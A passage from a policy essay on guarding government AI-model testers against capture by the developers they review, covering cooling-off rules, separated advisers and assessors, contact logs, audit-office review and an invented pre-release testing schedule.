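Off-site work has the most evidence against it of any item on Wills's list. It gives officials fewer chances to befriend the company's staff, but banks became riskier when office closures moved examiners farther away. AI testers already do much of their work through remote access. When they need to examine a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), they should do so at the developer's offices, because a copy kept elsewhere would give thieves another target.

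A cooling-off period removes the most obvious reward for leniency, a job straight afterwards. The patent studies suggest that this matters, although the bank studies found no general effect of such jobs. In AI, a ban of several years on working for any leading developer may deter specialists from ever joining the government. A narrower rule would bar people for a year from working for a developer whose model they had reviewed in the past two years, and would require them to stop reviewing its models as soon as job talks began. The supervisor could pay them during that year. If three people earning $200,000 each left the American centre, the payments would come to 6 per cent of its $10 million budget.

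Hiring from varied fields addresses cultural capture, because a tester who came from aircraft safety or hospital infection control has less reason to defer to a famous AI laboratory. Moss and Carpenter cite Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's finding that three American public health agencies with their own scientific expertise were more independent of industry than the firearms bureau was of gun dealers. However, these agencies differ in many other ways, and one of the three is the FDA, whose expertise did not prevent the problems with Aduhelm. Newcomers also need months to learn how the models work, and will depend on colleagues from the laboratories in the meantime.

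### Second opinions

Separating advisers from assessors spares officials from having to judge their own advice. The benefit is plausible but unproven, because the European Ombudsman's inquiry did not test whether overlap between the roles changes decisions. Separation takes staff time, and assessors may miss something that the advisers learned months earlier. An AI supervisor with few specialists could have the people who advise OpenAI assess Anthropic's models, and vice versa. The advisers could still explain the background to the assessors, but only in writing.

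Kwak recommends appointing a devil's advocate, whose job is to disagree. There is little evidence that this works, and it can easily become a ritual in which colleagues listen politely and change nothing. The role should pass to a different person for each review, and the official who signs the report should have to answer the objections in writing. Carmen Segarra's dismissal suggests that an agency needs this safeguard even after it has hired people to challenge the consensus.

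In a horizontal review, an AI supervisor could run the same test of biological safeguards on every leading developer's models in the same month, so that one team's leniency would stand out. This would add to the developers' work and give one team access to several companies' secrets. It would also miss leniency that all the teams share.

Evidence from banking gives better support for overlapping agencies, since supervision there seems to have softened once state and federal examiners began taking turns. Moss and Carpenter also cite a model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort in which dividing information between regulators makes collusion with industry harder. However, Nolan McCarty's analysis in the same book implies that splitting a small group of experts could leave each agency with too little knowledge and more dependent on the companies. Britain, the United States and the EU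 already have separate supervisors, so they could get the benefits of overlap by judging the same AI model independently.

The effectiveness of peer review depends on what the reviewers examine. The Federal Reserve's internal checks missed the problems at Silicon Valley Bank. Gujarat's colleges took their own readings instead of judging the auditor's paperwork. Peer reviewers in AI should also rerun some of the tests, which takes more resources than reading the report but lets them compare it with their own results.

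### Records and readers

A contact log records who spoke to whom, what they discussed, and any advice or requests they made. It is mainly useful to investigators, such as those who struggled to reconstruct the FDA's conversations with Biogen. No study shows that logs alone reduce capture. They take little time if entries are one or two lines long, but they may make people less frank.

A work-paper review checks the files of supervisory staff who leave for a developer, or for a law firm or foundation close to one. It takes little effort, because few people leave each year, and it can deter staff from favouring a future employer. It works only if departing staff have to report where they are going.

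Publishing findings after a model's release makes them harder to suppress. Moss and Carpenter describe research suggesting that public attention changes official behaviour. American legislators in the early twentieth century were more likely to depart from their usual votes after investigative journalism on an issue, and mine safety regulators became more aggressive after highly publicised disasters. Neither study concerned routine reports, which few people may read. Publication can also make a developer more guarded, and an overly detailed report can help attackers.

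Giving an outside body access to the regulator's files adds a reviewer that has not spent years working with the developer. Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups the regulator's information and powers, but a national audit office is a more realistic choice for secret material. Moss and Carpenter cite Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz's argument that a government office with a general remit is harder to capture than one that deals with a single issue. An audit office that also examines hospitals and defence contracts depends little on the goodwill of AI companies, but its staff would need technical help to understand the files.

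The EU already has part of such a system. In June it established a scientific panel of 60 independent experts under the AI Act. The Next Web reports that the Commission can use its investigative powers if the panel issues an alert about a dangerous model, and that a third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The panel's alerts are about developers' models, so someone else would still have to examine whether the AI Office had become too lenient.

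### One model from notice to publication

This invented schedule shows how the safeguards could fit together. The supervisor has 30 days of access to the model but cannot stop its release, which is on day 0.

| Day | What happens | What goes on file |
|---|---|---|
| −90 | The developer gives notice; the supervisor names two advisers and three assessors | Both sides start a contact log |
| −45 | The assessors write a test plan before they see the developer's results | Who proposed each test, and what result counts as serious |
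| −30 to −14 | The assessors test the model; a foreign supervisor tests the same version separately | Results, and any access the developer refused |
| −14 to −9 | The developer comments on the draft | Written comments, each change and the reason for it |
| −9 to −5 | The devil's advocate and any dissenting staff object | Objections and the director's replies |
| −5 to 0 | The assessors retest any fixes; the findings go to the developer's board | Retest results and the developer's response |
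| 30 | The supervisor publishes a short report | A confidential annex with details of attacks |
| 180 | The supervisor publishes the log; an audit office picks files to reread | The audit office's conclusions |

In the first weeks, the developer asks whether 200 test questions about biological weapons will be enough. An adviser recommends 500 and records the advice in one line, which the assessors can read later. The assessors have not advised on this model. In their plan, they count a method that gets past the safeguards in more than five of 100 attempts as a serious problem.

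The assessors find a way of rephrasing questions that gets past the filter in 12 of 100 attempts, and their draft report rates the finding "serious". The developer says they tested an old filter, so they repeat the test with the current one, and the figure falls to seven. The developer also asks them to leave the wording of the attack out of the public report, and they agree. Finally, it asks them to downgrade the finding to "moderate" because a trained biologist could find the same information elsewhere. It offers no new evidence for this, and seven is still above the limit the assessors had set, so they keep the rating and print the developer's objection next to it.

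The developer promises a stronger filter. The devil's advocate doubts that it will stop other ways of rephrasing the questions, and one assessor writes that the release should wait until they know whether it will. The director replies in writing that a retest will settle the matter. The objection and the reply go to the audit office the same day, so the assessor doesn't have to rely on the manager who overruled them. The assessors then try new variations of the attack, and two of 100 attempts succeed.

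The developer releases the model on schedule. Its documentation describes the government's tests only in words the supervisor has approved, so that customers don't mistake three weeks of testing for an endorsement. A month later, the public report gives the version tested, the days of access, any refusals, the finding before and after the fix, and the number of written objections. The contact log follows five months after that, with job titles instead of names for junior staff. By then the developer has probably moved on to a newer model, and the log is less sensitive.

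If the developer had refused to strengthen the filter, the supervisor could have told the board and published the finding on the day of release. Under the AI Act, the EU AI Office could have gone further and required a change or restricted the model.

A supervisor of this kind needs six people for each release, including the devil's advocate. The comments, objections and retest take up nearly half of the 30 days, and two more weeks of testing might have revealed another flaw. A supervisor that gets only ten days should probably shorten the comment period to a day and hear the devil's advocate after release. It should keep the written test plan, which it can finish before access begins.

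### Who has to agree

| Who has to act | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| The supervisor alone | Rotation, varied hiring, devil's advocate, adviser-assessor separation, its own contact log, written dissent, work-paper review, horizontal reviews of models already on sale |
| The supervisor with developers' consent | The developer's own log, equal access for two supervisors before release, approval of how the developer describes the tests, a pool for auditors |
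| The legislature | Guaranteed access before release, long cooling-off periods, compulsory fees for a pool, an outside body's right to confidential files and to go to court |

The first group is the place to start, because the British and American centres could adopt most of it within months. Separation, written dissent and a log need no funding beyond staff time. But an agency that adopts these safeguards by memo can also drop them by memo, as the Federal Reserve did when it restricted horizontal reviews this year.

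The second group's weakness is that a developer may agree to equal access for two supervisors while its models are passing, then withdraw when one supervisor finds something serious. The public report should therefore record refusals. The accord is a chance to get six companies to agree at once, before its auditors have written any harsh reports.

Laws take longer to put in place than other safeguards, but only a law requiring developers to share their models would let a supervisor publish a harsh finding without fear of losing access to the next one. Britain's National Audit Office already audits government departments, including the one that houses the UK AI Security Institute, and the GAO does similar work in the United States. Neither can make a developer give government testers an unreleased model.

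### Scarce experts, secrets and talk off the record

There may be too few experts to fill all these roles. Swapping advisers and assessors between developers and using people from outside AI to check the paperwork both help. Wills thinks governments can compete for talent by offering public service and decision-making authority, even if they can't match industry salaries. The British and American centres have little authority to offer, so stronger legal powers might also help them recruit.

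*Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded body that could pay market wages and borrow staff from the laboratories to help write audit rules. It argues that a formal process would be better than today's quiet lobbying. That may be true, but each member company would have a seat on the body's board. A safer version would use a levy fixed by law, so developers could not threaten the budget, and would let borrowed staff explain the technology but not vote on the rules.

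Trade secrets and security justify restricting who reads a document more than they justify not writing it. A log can say that two people discussed a new training method without describing the method. Security-cleared auditors can read the full file on the supervisor's premises, and attack details can stay in the annex. If a developer and a supervisor disagree about what to remove from a public report, the audit office should decide, because a company can claim that almost any embarrassing information is a trade secret. The extra records create a new theft risk, so the supervisor should keep them off the internet and set a date for destroying them after the audits are complete.

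The hardest objection is that logs will push conversation off the record. The risk is greater where contact is voluntary, because the developer can choose to disclose nothing. Suppose a developer tells its supervisor about 20 problems a year, and staff act firmly on 60 per cent of them, or 12. With logs and separate assessors, they act firmly on 85 per cent. The safeguards are then a net benefit as long as the developer still mentions at least 15 problems, because staff would act firmly on about 12.8 of those, compared with 12 before.

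In general, if the safeguards raise the share of problems that staff act on from *a* to *b*, the public gains as long as the developer holds back less than

1 − *a*/*b*

of what it used to disclose. In this example that is 29 per cent. For a good supervisor whose staff already act on 90 per cent of problems, and would act on 95 per cent with the safeguards, it is only 5 per cent. A sound supervisor can therefore lose more from a clumsy logging rule than it gains. The formula counts every problem equally and ignores what the supervisor finds through its own tests, which a developer cannot hold back so easily.

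Two rules would reduce the loss of candour. First, advice would count only if it is in the log, so a developer that wants to show later that an official approved its test plan would have its own reason to insist on an entry. Second, a developer that promptly reports a problem would get a fixed period to repair it before the supervisor publishes anything, unless people are in immediate danger. The American aviation reporting programmes work on similar terms.

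Some talk will still move to dinners and private phones. Officials can reduce it by changing findings only because of material on file, so that developers gain less from private talks. European drug regulation offers a way to check how much publication deters companies. If requests for the European Medicines Agency's advice have fallen sharply since it began publishing summaries in 2019, but the number of new medicines hasn't dropped, that would suggest companies value secrecy more than advice.
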